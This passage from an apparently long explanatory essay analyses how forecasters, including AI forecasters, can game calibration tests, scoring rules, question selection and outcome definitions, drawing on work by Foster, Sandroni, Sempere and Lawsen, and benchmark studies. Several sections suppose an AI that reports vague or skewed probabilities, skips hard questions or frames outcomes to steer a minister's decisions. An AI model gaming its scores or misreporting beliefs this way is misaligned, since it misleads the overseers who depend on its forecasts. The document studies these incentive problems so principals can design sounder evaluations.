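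This strategy fails a proper calibration test, which checks the days with each report separately. No fixed rule can guarantee passing it. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that an opponent who knew each forecast could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. It would then rain after every report of 30% and stay dry after every report of 60%, so the gap would always be at least 50 points.

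Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run by picking its reports partly at random, even if it knows nothing about how the outcomes arise. A forecaster that doesn't randomise has no such guarantee, because some sequence of outcomes will leave it miscalibrated. The proof assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on that day's random draw, which is a safe assumption for rain.

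Foster later gave a shorter proof that shows how the forecaster does it, and Carvajal, in *Statistical Calibration*, simplified it further. Suppose the forecaster reports only multiples of 10%. For each possible report, it keeps a tally of how many more rainy days there have been than the report implied, counting only the days it gave that report. The tally for 0% can never be negative, and the tally for 100% can never be positive. So either some tally is zero, and the forecaster can safely use that report, or there are two adjacent reports where the lower has a positive tally and the higher has a negative one.

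Suppose it rained on 6 more days than expected when the forecaster said 40%, and on 3 fewer than expected when it said 50%. The forecaster now picks between the two at random, saying 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain worsens the tally for 40% if it said 40%, and improves the tally for 50% if it said 50%. A dry day does the reverse. It chose these probabilities so that 1/3 × 6 equals 2/3 × 3, which makes the expected harm and benefit almost cancel, whether or not it rains. The small remainder comes from the ten-point gap between the two forecasts. Repeating this every day keeps the tallies small compared with the number of days, and using a finer scale of forecasts brings the forecaster arbitrarily close to perfect calibration.

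This forecaster has no information about tomorrow's rain. If the 90% and 10% days in the example alternate unpredictably, its expected average Brier penalty is at least 0.25, even though its calibration error approaches zero.

### Harder tests fail too

Such a forecaster can also pass more demanding checks, including separate calibration tests for even days or for days that follow rain. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) showed that a forecaster can pass any list of such tests at once, even an infinite list of all the tests that a computer could run. However, no computer could carry out the forecasting method in that extreme case.

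Olszewski and Sandroni proved a more general result, which Shmaya (2008) describes as an extension of a theorem Sandroni published in 2003. If a test is unlikely to fail a forecaster that reports the true probabilities, whatever they are, and depends only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes observed so far, then a forecaster that knows nothing has a random strategy that passes with almost the same guaranteed probability as an expert that knows the truth. The result applies to calibration tests and to tests that compare how likely the observed data were under the forecasts and under an alternative theory.

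The proof again uses a game between the forecaster and Nature, which the forecaster wins by passing the test. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which Nature would choose each sequence of weather, it could very likely pass by reporting them, because the test rarely fails a forecaster that reports the true probabilities. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy that Nature could use. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that the forecaster has a single random strategy that does almost as well against all of them. The theorem requires some technical conditions, which Olszewski and Sandroni meet by restricting the forecaster to a finite set of possible reports each day.

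More data and harsher punishments for failing do not help the principal. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if the terms are good enough for every informed expert to accept the test, an ignorant one will accept it too, even if it judges its prospects by assuming the worst possible weather.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test, or knows the odds of each test if the principal picks one at random. No single strategy passes all such tests, so a principal who can keep the test secret has some protection. The proof shows only that a passing strategy exists. A real forecaster might not be able to compute it, and the theorem does not show that any forecaster has learned such a strategy. Still, if the forecaster knew the test and had reason to game it, a pass cannot by itself prove that the forecaster knows anything about the events it forecasts.

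### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

The theorem does not rule out better tests if the principal can demand more than a daily forecast. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) describes a test in which the forecaster must give a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every event after every possible history. The test assigns each theory a set of infinite weather sequences. This set is certain to contain the actual sequence if the theory is true, but it is small in a technical sense called category I. The forecaster passes if the actual sequence is in the set for its theory.

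To stop an ignorant forecaster from passing by luck, Dekel and Feinberg (2006) use an uncountably infinite collection of sequences, chosen so that each small set contains only countably many of them. They remove these sequences from every theory's set, except for those to which the theory itself gives a positive probability. On a sequence from the collection, a forecaster therefore passes only if its theory gave that exact sequence a positive probability. Even if it chooses its theory at random, it can do this for only countably many sequences, and it is sure to fail on all the others. Dekel and Feinberg needed the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove, but Olszewski and Sandroni later did without it in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

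These tests guarantee that an ignorant forecaster fails on some sequences, but the sequence that occurs may not be one of them. They also require the forecaster to give a complete theory in advance. For whether it will rain on each of the next 30 days, such a theory contains more than a billion forecasts, one for every possible history, although a formula might generate them. Many forecasters can't provide a complete theory because they don't know the probability of rain on a given day until shortly before it.

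The theorem also may not apply when the principal already knows something about the events. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their result does not extend to cases where the principal knows the probability is never near 50%. If the city knew that every day had either a 90% or a 10% chance of rain, it could identify the vague AI from a single report of 50%.

The principal can also compare rival forecasters, as economists including Al-Najjar and Weinstein, and Feinberg and Stewart, have proposed, by grouping the days by both forecasters' reports at once. Suppose an honest rival with the same information says 90% on the ten days when the vague AI says 50% to keep events going. It should rain on about nine of these ten days. If the chance really were 50%, nine or more rainy days would occur only about 1% of the time. The principal can now detect the AI's vagueness because the rival's reports separate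 the days the AI merged. But this requires a rival that has the information and does not withhold it on the same days.

### Calibration measures that don't reward misreporting

The usual calibration measures can even reward an informed forecaster for lying. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with days that come in groups of three. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is certain to be dry and the third is certain to be rainy. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. The share of first days with rain will usually differ from half by chance, so the honest forecaster's measured calibration error will usually be slightly above zero.

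A dishonest forecaster can reduce its calibration error to exactly zero. If it rains on the first day, the forecaster also says 50% on the second, though it knows that day will be dry. If the first day is dry, it says 50% on the third, though it knows that day will be rainy. Each group then contains two reports of 50%, one for a rainy day and one for a dry day. But the forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

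Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster that knows the true probabilities minimises its expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them. If the forecaster doesn't know them, its beliefs take their place. This is the same idea as propriety, applied to a whole record instead of a single forecast. A useful measure also has to be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's average error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's average error does not. The Brier penalty is truthful but not complete, because a forecaster that correctly says 50% for coin flips has an average penalty of 0.25 however many flips it forecasts.

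Their own measure calculates the error on a random selection of the days. The forecaster doesn't know which of its past errors will count, so it gains little by cancelling them out. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable one, so misreporting can still bring some reward. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found that a forecaster can also lower its expected error under U-calibration, a measure designed around the needs of people who act on forecasts, by reporting less certainty than it has.

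When forecasts come one after another, some reward for misreporting is unavoidable. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure can then be exactly truthful, complete and sound. Suppose the first half of the days are coin flips and the second half are certain to be rainy. Very rarely, all the coin flips come up dry. An honest forecaster's reports of 50% then look badly wrong, but it can repair its record by also saying 50% on the rainy days. If there are enough days, any complete and sound measure that ignores their order must give the repaired record a lower error than the honest one. A longer argument covers the other measures.

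But such opportunities can be extremely rare, so a measure can be very close to truthful. Gokul and colleagues build one that subtracts an allowance for chance from an ordinary calibration error, then adds a small multiple of the average Brier penalty. For long sequences, honest forecasting comes within a tiny fraction of the best achievable result. The weight on the Brier penalty shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows, so the added penalty for being vague on a fixed share of days shrinks too.

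A calibration measure can be exactly truthful if the outcomes are independent and the forecaster makes all its reports before learning any of them. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, Hartline and colleagues' measure divides the forecasts into two bins, those below the cutoff and those above. It adds up the differences between reports and outcomes in each bin, squares each total, and divides the sum of the two squares by the square of the number of forecasts. It then averages the results over all possible cutoffs.

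Ordinary binned measures divide each bin's error by the bin's size, which lets a forecaster score better by changing how its reports fall into bins. Hartline and colleagues omit this division. For independent outcomes, the variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances, so the part of the expected error due to chance is the same however the forecasts are binned. Misreporting therefore cannot reduce the expected error and may increase it.

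But some lies do as well as honesty. Suppose the forecaster knows that a list of 1,000 days contains exactly 500 with a 90% chance of rain and 500 with a 10% chance. If it says 50% on all of them, its reports add up to the same total as the true probabilities, and its expected error is the same as an honest forecaster's. The same is true if it says 50% on only ten chosen days of each kind. So on a fixed list of questions, the measure is truthful only in the weaker sense that corresponds to a proper score, not a strictly proper one.

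Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty beats every other policy if the forecaster must commit to a rule for turning evidence into reports before the days are drawn at random. The number of days of each kind then varies by chance, so the errors from merging them no longer cancel exactly. But a calibrated forecaster's expected error is its Brier penalty divided by the number of forecasts. With 1,000 days, always saying 50% instead of reporting honestly raises this error from 0.00009 to 0.00025, and saying 50% on 2% of days raises it by only 0.0000032.

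## Choosing which questions to answer

The AI in the previous section that wanted certain outdoor events to go ahead had to forecast 50% on ten days with a 90% chance of rain, which slightly worsened its score. If the city had let it skip days, it could have skipped those ten and forecast honestly on all the others. Its calibration would have been perfect, and its expected average Brier penalty would have been 0.09, the same as for an honest forecaster that answered every day.

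A strictly proper score can't prevent this, because it only determines the best answer to a question somebody has already asked, not whether the forecaster answers or who picks the questions. Those choices depend on how the principal combines scores across questions, and the incentives are much larger than those for small misreports.

### Averages, totals and baselines

An honest forecaster with belief *p* has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The difference is 0.2025. To raise its expected penalty by that much on a single question, a forecaster would have to report a probability 45 percentage points away from its belief.

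A forecaster that wants a low average penalty therefore prefers easy questions. If the principal scores it on the total penalty instead, every answer about an uncertain event adds to that total, and the forecaster does best by not answering. The principal could instead pay a fixed amount per answer and subtract the penalty. With a payment above 0.25, the forecaster expects to gain from every honest answer and wants to give as many as possible. With a payment of 0.10, it answers only when its belief is below about 11% or above about 89%.

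The principal can also subtract the forecaster's penalty from the penalty of a baseline forecast *b*, such as the crowd's median. The forecaster expects the baseline's penalty to be p(1 − p) + (b − p)² and its own to be p(1 − p), so its expected gain is (b − p)². The difficulty of the question cancels out, and the forecaster now looks for questions on which it disagrees with the baseline.

The table applies these rules to two questions. On question A, the forecaster's belief is 50% and the baseline is 70%. On question B, both are 95%.

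| What the principal counts | Question A | Question B | Forecaster's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | 0.25 | 0.0475 | Answer only B |
| Total penalty | 0.25 | 0.0475 | Answer neither |
| 0.30 per answer, minus the penalty | +0.05 | +0.2525 | Answer both |
| Total improvement on the baseline | +0.04 | 0 | Answer A, indifferent about B |

The principal often benefits from rewarding disagreement, because it learns little from a forecaster that repeats the baseline. But the forecaster's gain depends only on the size of the disagreement, regardless of the stakes. Correcting the chance of a dam failure from 1% to 4% earns 0.0009, while correcting the chance of a delayed press conference from 60% to 70% earns 0.01, about eleven times as much.

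### What Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021

These problems have occurred in practice on public forecasting platforms, where mostly unpaid volunteers forecast world events. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus as they worked at the time.

A forecaster that wants to keep its average penalty of 0.09 from rising should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if it knows the probability exactly. Between 30% and 70%, answering is certain to raise the average. A forecast of 40%, for example, receives a penalty of at least 0.16 whatever the outcome.

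Scoring forecasters by their average improvement on the crowd leaves a similar problem. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it will not happen. Reporting 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.0025 (Sempere and Lawsen give 0.00125, but the conclusion is the same). They observed that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so such a forecaster would lower its average by correcting the crowd on this question.

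CSET-Foretell added up the improvements instead, which removes this reason to skip questions but rewards copying. If a platform compares a forecaster's penalty with the average penalty of the others, anyone who reports the average of the others' forecasts is sure to do better than that benchmark, unless the others all agree. For example, suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average of 60%. If the event happens, the copier's penalty is 0.16 and the average of the other two is 0.20. If it does not, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.40. Either way, the copier gains 0.04, the variance of the two forecasts, without knowing anything about the question.

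At the time, Metaculus used a points system that also rewarded answering many questions. One of the two authors, who was among its top 50 forecasters, guessed that someone who simply copied the crowd's median could reach the top 100 within a few months.

Sempere and Lawsen also found that Good Judgment Open's score was improper, because the outcome affected how much each day's forecast counted. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and settles as "no". If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster that believes 10% therefore does best to report 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, in those first two weeks. The company behind the platform told them it already knew of the flaw and used a proper score on its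 in-house platform.

### The same platforms now

According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in 2023, the platform still adds up each forecaster's improvements on the crowd and scores a skipped question as 0. It measures improvement against the median penalty, not the average. On a yes-or-no question, the median forecast normally gets the median penalty, so copying it also scores 0. The platform also still weights scores by the share of possible days on which a forecaster had an active forecast, so the incentive to start too high presumably remains.

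CSET-Foretell became part of a University of Maryland programme and later of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which RAND has since closed. In its last years, staff chose questions to meet the needs of researchers and policymakers, but forecasters could skip any they felt unable to judge (RAND, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024).

Metaculus has changed the most. Its tournaments now use a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the other forecasters' scores on the same question. A forecaster that trusts its own beliefs never expects a negative Peer score, so it has no reason to skip a question if the scores are summed. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* states that a tournament ranks forecasters by this sum, counting skipped questions as 0, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the sum. A forecaster that doubles its total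 by answering more questions therefore roughly quadruples its prize, although squaring can also reward risky forecasts. Copying the crowd still tends to earn a positive score, so Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions.

For a separate medal, Metaculus wanted to reward people who answer fewer questions but answer them well. When it ranked users by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky, according to its explanation of its scoring. When it required 30 questions, all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. It then brought anyone with fewer than 40 answers up to 40 by adding imaginary questions with a score of 0. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a similar adjustment in research on forecasting tournaments, so that people who rarely took part do not look artificially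 good or bad.

The current version of the medal, described in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, requires the equivalent of 30 questions answered for their whole duration. Beyond that minimum, forecasters again have an incentive to be selective. A forecaster with an average score of +20 would expect to lower that average by answering a question on which it expects +5, even though the answer would improve on the crowd's forecast.

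A second medal is based on the sum of a forecaster's scores, measured against a baseline of 50%. A forecaster that is 95% sure of an answer expects 71 points on that question, and one that is 50% sure expects none, so this medal rewards answering many questions, especially those with fairly obvious answers.

### Skipped and skewed questions in AI benchmarks

ForecastBench, a leading benchmark for AI forecasters, gives each system a set of questions and fills in any forecasts the system leaves out. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others come from databases on topics such as share prices and armed conflicts. The benchmark replaces a missing forecast with the crowd's forecast on a market question and with 50% on a database question. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) recognised that using the crowd's forecast might seem too generous,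 but they did not want systems to gain an advantage by copying it from the market websites. The leading models answered every question, so neither rule affected them.

The benchmark also subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the penalty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. This allows comparisons between forecasters that answered different questions, but the comparisons are only as reliable as the estimates. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that its human forecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable.

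Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI systems. If its general tournament rules apply to them, a skipped question scores 0, so a system lowers its expected score by skipping a question on which it expects to outperform its rivals.

Even when every system answers every question, the choice of questions can favour some systems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical benchmark in which 50 questions have a 50% base rate and 50 have a 5% base rate. A forecaster that predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions gets an average penalty of 0.125. A forecaster that knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers its penalty on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and ranks higher. A principal worried about rare disasters might well prefer the first forecaster.

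Paleka and colleagues also show how uneven the subject matter can be. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions in a table they reproduce, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. These questions followed a few templates, and many asked whether a number would rise, so a system could do well overall by being good at one kind of extrapolation.

Other benchmarks use questions that have already been settled. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes one with a fixed list of 1,907, so researchers don't have to wait for results. But Paleka and colleagues warn that restricting a list to settled questions can reveal the answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher puts the question to an AI in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already been settled, the answer must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset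 had been settled early in this way. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test whatever the answer. Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have proved that such flaws inflated the published results.

### An AI that proposes its own questions

A principal may want an AI to suggest what to ask, since the AI may know of dangers that nobody else has considered. Suppose the ministry is responsible for 100 districts. Ten have a 30% chance of flooding this year and the other 90 have a 2% chance, so the average chance is 4.8%. The minister has time to read ten forecasts, and the AI picks the districts.

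An AI that wants more barriers picks the ten dangerous districts, while one that wants fewer picks ten safe ones. Both report what they believe. If the minister assumes that the ten districts are typical, she will think that the average risk is 30% in the first case and 2% in the second. She could avoid this mistake if she knew how the AI chose. For example, if she knew that it always picks the most dangerous districts, she could infer that the rest are safer. But she can't infer this if the AI's preferences are hidden.

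An AI that aims only to improve its score may also choose its questions badly. Its expected penalty is 0.21 for a dangerous district and 0.0196 for a safe one, so an AI judged by its average penalty would tell the minister only about safe districts. If the ministry instead measures improvement on a baseline of 4.8%, the AI expects to gain 0.0635 from a dangerous district and 0.0008 from a safe one, so it picks the dangerous districts, which the minister most needs to hear about. With a baseline of 50%, it expects to gain 0.04 from a dangerous district and 0.23 from a safe one, so it picks safe districts again. If it can propose any question, it does even better with one whose answer is almost certain, such as whether the ministry's building will still be standing tomorrow.

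Rewarding the proposals separately is difficult because somebody has to measure how useful a question is. Metaculus awards medals for writing questions, based on how many people forecast on them. An AI trained on such a reward would presumably learn to ask popular questions, which may not be the important ones.

Automatically generated questions can be skewed even when nothing in the system favours any outcome. Researchers have used language models to turn news articles into questions that somebody could have asked before the events. Paleka and colleagues point out that news articles cover things that happened more than things that unsurprisingly did not. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this in advance, and the detail suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over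 90% of the questions in the dataset containing this one were too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.

### Taking the choice away

The principal can fix the list of questions in advance, so that the forecaster influences what the principal thinks about only through its answers. But a danger that nobody at the ministry has thought of will not be on the list. The discretion also passes to whoever writes the list and words the questions.

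A fixed list of questions does little if the forecaster can leave blanks, so Sempere and Lawsen suggest making all answers compulsory. This forces people to spend time on questions they know nothing about, but an AI can answer 100 questions almost as easily as ten, so the ministry could demand forecasts for all 100 districts and sort them itself. But compulsory answers can still be dishonest. The AI that wanted events to go ahead could return to reporting 50% on its ten days, which would lower its score too little for the city to notice.

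Sempere and Lawsen also suggest scoring each skipped question as if the forecaster had reported the crowd's median, and averaging over all the questions, so that skipping the hard ones no longer improves the average. The forecaster's incentives are the same as when the principal adds up improvements on the median, because the two results differ only by a constant and a change of scale. An earlier post written in collaboration with Sempere, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, suggests that the two methods may differ mainly in how people experience the score.

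Filling in unanswered questions with a baseline forecast lets an AI leave a wrong baseline uncorrected with little effect on its score. If the crowd puts the chance of a flood at 45% and the AI believes it is 55%, staying silent keeps the forecast below the ministry's threshold and worsens the AI's expected score by only 0.01. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster scored on its total improvement over a crowd baseline could also open puppet accounts and enter bad forecasts on questions that few others answer, making its own forecasts look better by comparison.

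Random sampling prevents both the principal and the forecaster from picking questions that suit them. If the minister reads about a random sample of ten districts, their expected average risk is 4.8%, regardless of which districts the AI would have chosen. But there is a 33% chance that the sample contains none of the ten dangerous districts. To draw dangerous districts more often, the ministry would first have to know which ones they are, which is what it consulted the AI to find out.

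Sampling also requires a pool to draw from. Nobody has a complete list of the questions worth asking about the future, as the ministry does of its districts. If the AI supplies a pool of 1,000 questions and 900 of them are about floods, about nine in ten of the questions drawn at random will be too.

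## Choosing the outcomes, the definitions and the level of detail

Even when the questions are fixed, somebody has to decide what the possible answers are. If the minister asks what the river will do this spring, the AI could give her the chance of a flood, or separate chances for flooded fields and flooded homes. A principal can score a forecast only once there is an outcome space, the list of mutually exclusive possibilities among which the forecast divides its probability. The proof that honesty is best assumes this list is fixed, so a forecaster that also supplies the list can choose between several honest reports.

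### Merging two outcomes

Suppose the AI believes there is a 50% chance that the river stays within its banks (A), a 30% chance that it floods only fields (B) and a 20% chance that it floods homes (C). An honest forecast on these three outcomes has an expected logarithmic score of

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −1.030.

If the AI merges B and C into "a flood", it has two outcomes at 50% each, and its expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. Both forecasts are honest, but the vaguer one scores better, and the minister no longer learns how likely homes are to flood. The improvement of 0.337 is large, equal to what a forecaster that believed 50% would expect to lose by reporting 85% on a yes-or-no question. If the AI merged all three outcomes into one, it would get a perfect score of 0 but give the minister no information.

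The principal could instead measure the AI against a baseline that gives every listed outcome the same probability. On three outcomes, this baseline scores ln(1/3), or −1.099, and the AI beats it by 0.069. On the merged list, the baseline scores −0.693, the same as the AI, so the AI now prefers the detailed forecast.

The same happens with the Brier penalty for several outcomes, which sums the squared gaps across all outcomes. With two outcomes, this is twice the penalty used so far. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 0.62 with three outcomes and 0.50 when B and C are merged. The table also shows the other possible mergers.

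| Outcomes on the list | Expected logarithmic score | Gain over even odds | Expected Brier penalty | Reduction compared with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −1.030 | 0.069 | 0.62 | 0.047 |
| A, "B or C" | −0.693 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, "A or C" | −0.611 | 0.082 | 0.42 | 0.080 |
| C, "A or B" | −0.500 | 0.193 | 0.32 | 0.180 |
| "A, B or C" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI measured against even odds therefore does best with only two outcomes, flooded homes and everything else, even though the full list is more detailed. The baseline changes with the list. Even odds give flooded homes a one in three chance on the full list but a one in two chance on the shorter one, which is further from the AI's belief of 20%. The shorter list happens to suit a minister who worries about homes, but it gives her no information about the fields.

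### The chain rule of the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score has a property that makes forecasts with different levels of detail comparable. The AI's 30% for flooded fields is the product of its 50% chance of any flood and a 60% chance that a flood, if it comes, reaches only fields. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if only fields flood, the AI scores

ln 0.3 = ln 0.5 + ln 0.6, or −1.204 = −0.693 − 0.511.

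In general, if the AI reports *r*<sub>B</sub> and *r*<sub>C</sub> for the two kinds of flood and B happens,

ln *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*r*<sub>B</sub> + *r*<sub>C</sub>) + ln(*r*<sub>B</sub> / (*r*<sub>B</sub> + *r*<sub>C</sub>)).

The first term on the right is the score on the merged list, and the second is the score on the detail, meaning which kind of flood it was. If the river stays within its banks, the AI scores ln 0.5 on either list because there is no detail to score. So, by the chain rule, the score on the fine outcomes equals the score on the coarse ones plus the score on the detail, whatever the AI reports and whatever happens. On average, this gives −1.030 = −0.693 + 0.5 × (−0.673).

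The score on the detail is never positive, so the raw score rewards vagueness. But a principal can now compare a detailed forecaster with a rival that reported only the chance of a flood, by adding up the detailed forecaster's flood probabilities, comparing the two on the merged list, and scoring the detail separately.

It can also complete the rival's forecast with a split chosen in advance, such as half fields and half homes. A report of 50% for a flood then counts as 25% for each kind. Its expected score is −1.040, 0.010 below that of the detailed forecast. Under this rule an AI never expects to gain by leaving out detail, and it expects to lose whenever it disagrees with the split. However, a loss of 0.010 would not deter an AI that had a strong reason to withhold its view of the homes.

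The Brier penalty does not follow this rule. If only fields flood, the detailed forecast gets a penalty of 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2², or 0.78. The merged forecast gets 0.50 and the detail gets 0.32, for a total of 0.82. If the river stays within its banks, the penalty is 0.38 on the detailed list and 0.50 on the merged one, although the AI gave that outcome 50% both times. The two penalties differ because the Brier penalty also depends on how a forecast spreads its probability over the outcomes that did not happen.

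The Brier penalty also gives little weight to detail about unlikely outcomes. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing, and the AI believes that if it fails, the cause is 90% likely to be an earthquake and 10% likely to be sabotage. If the AI reports the two causes as equally likely, its expected logarithmic score falls by 0.0037. Its expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.00003, because the penalty weights an error in the relative likelihood of the causes by the square of the 1% chance of failure.

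### Two definitions and one headline

The forecaster can choose how to define a vague outcome such as "unrest". An AI might believe there is an 80% chance of at least one protest with more than 1,000 people in the capital this year, and a 10% chance that the government declares a state of emergency. Both are reasonable definitions of unrest, and both probabilities are honest. But readers who remember only the headline will remember an "80% chance of unrest" or a "10% chance of unrest", depending on which definition the AI chose.

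An AI that reported 80% for the state of emergency would add 0.49 to its expected Brier penalty on that yes-or-no question. If it chooses the protest definition instead, it can report 80% honestly. Its expected penalty is then 0.16, compared with 0.09 for an honest report on the emergency, so rewarding a low average penalty would give it a slight reason to choose the emergency definition. If the principal instead measures improvement on a crowd that agrees with the AI about both events, the AI can choose either definition without changing its expected score.

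The AI has the same freedom in choosing thresholds and deadlines. If it thinks the river's peak is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 7 metres, it can report a 75% chance that the river will exceed 4 metres or a 25% chance that it will exceed 6. If it thinks an accident has a 3% chance of happening each month, it can report a chance of about 31% within a year or about 97% within ten years.

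The forecaster can also use a catch-all category for outcomes it would prefer not to discuss. If it lists three causes of a power cut and gives 30% to "something else", its score is the same whether it has a particular cause in mind or no idea what else might be responsible. Listing that cause separately would worsen the raw expected score, as any split does, unless the AI is certain which part of the category will occur.

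### Disputed outcomes

A definition can also fail after everyone has made their forecasts. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil (2021) distinguishes ambiguous questions, where it is unclear what would count as a yes, from misaligned ones, where the wording is clear but doesn't match what the asker wanted to know.

The betting site TradeSports once offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The department told TradeSports that it would not confirm this because the details were a matter of national security. TradeSports settled the contract as "no" and said that traders were obliged to know the rules. A forecaster that believed a launch had a 60% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of being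 officially confirmed if it did, should have reported 30%. Anyone who took that number as the chance of a launch would have thought a launch half as likely as the forecaster did.

Gil thinks most traders had ignored the problem of confirmation, so their prices were still informative about the launch and the traders bore the cost. An AI trained on many settled questions might learn to forecast the official settlement more closely. This would improve its score but make its answers less useful whenever the settlement differs from what happened.

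The other kind of failure occurred in a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016. They bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" meant. For example, a company's test kitchen that might have counted as the restaurant served cultured meat but at first gave it away. The two chose an arbiter, who was still uncertain after deciding.

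The flood example shows what such ambiguity does to a forecast. If the question mentions only "a flood" and the AI thinks there is an even chance that the official will count flooded fields, its best report is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 35%. This is still a single best report, but it depends on a guess about the official, and the AI could defend any number from 20% to 50% by claiming a different guess. (An AI might also try to influence the official, a problem that belongs with forecasts that affect outcomes.)

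Many platforms cancel unclear questions instead, which changes the best report again. The AI believes there is a 20% chance that homes will flood and a 30% chance that only fields will. If the principal cancels the question whenever only fields flood, the AI's report matters only in the other cases, so its best report is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. Gil mentions that Augur, a prediction market, let people bet on a question being invalidated. Making "cancelled" a separate outcome in this way would let the AI report the 30% too.

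### The list changes what people believe

So far the list of outcomes has varied while the forecaster's beliefs stayed fixed, but the list also affects the probabilities people state. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) compares two ways of asking about next week's weather. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day suggests two outcomes, Sunday or not Sunday. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. The event is the same, but people's answers are biased towards one half with the first question and one seventh with the second.

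Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They propose that people start by giving every listed outcome equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the effect for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

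The effect also appears when people have money at stake. A study by the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues, reported by Caltech, included 6.3 million starts in horse races between 1992 and 2001. Bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running, as they would if they started by giving each horse an equal chance. A more recent replication of Fox and Rottenstreich's work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported partition dependence overall but found that it varied more with context than expected.

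*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a weighted average of the person's underlying judgement and an equal share for each listed outcome. Suppose the equal share has a weight of 30% and an expert's underlying judgement is that homes have a 20% chance of flooding. On the list A, B, C, the expert states 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 24%. The stated probability rises to 29% if the list has only "homes flood" and "homes do not flood", and falls to 17% if the list splits the harmless outcomes into nine water levels.

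An AI that writes the list for a panel of human experts could therefore move their answer by 12 percentage points without stating any probability itself. The paper also proposes a correction based on the model, with preliminary evidence that it reduces the bias.

### Do language models have the same bias?

Several experiments from 2026 show that language models and related systems, like people, give probabilities that depend on how the question groups the outcomes, but the pattern is different.

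Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share's next-day return was to fall within various ranges. They put each question in a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers. In a particularly bad case, a model gave 40.0% to a small loss and 38.3% to a small gain, but 81.7% to the range that combined the two, instead of their sum, 78.3%.

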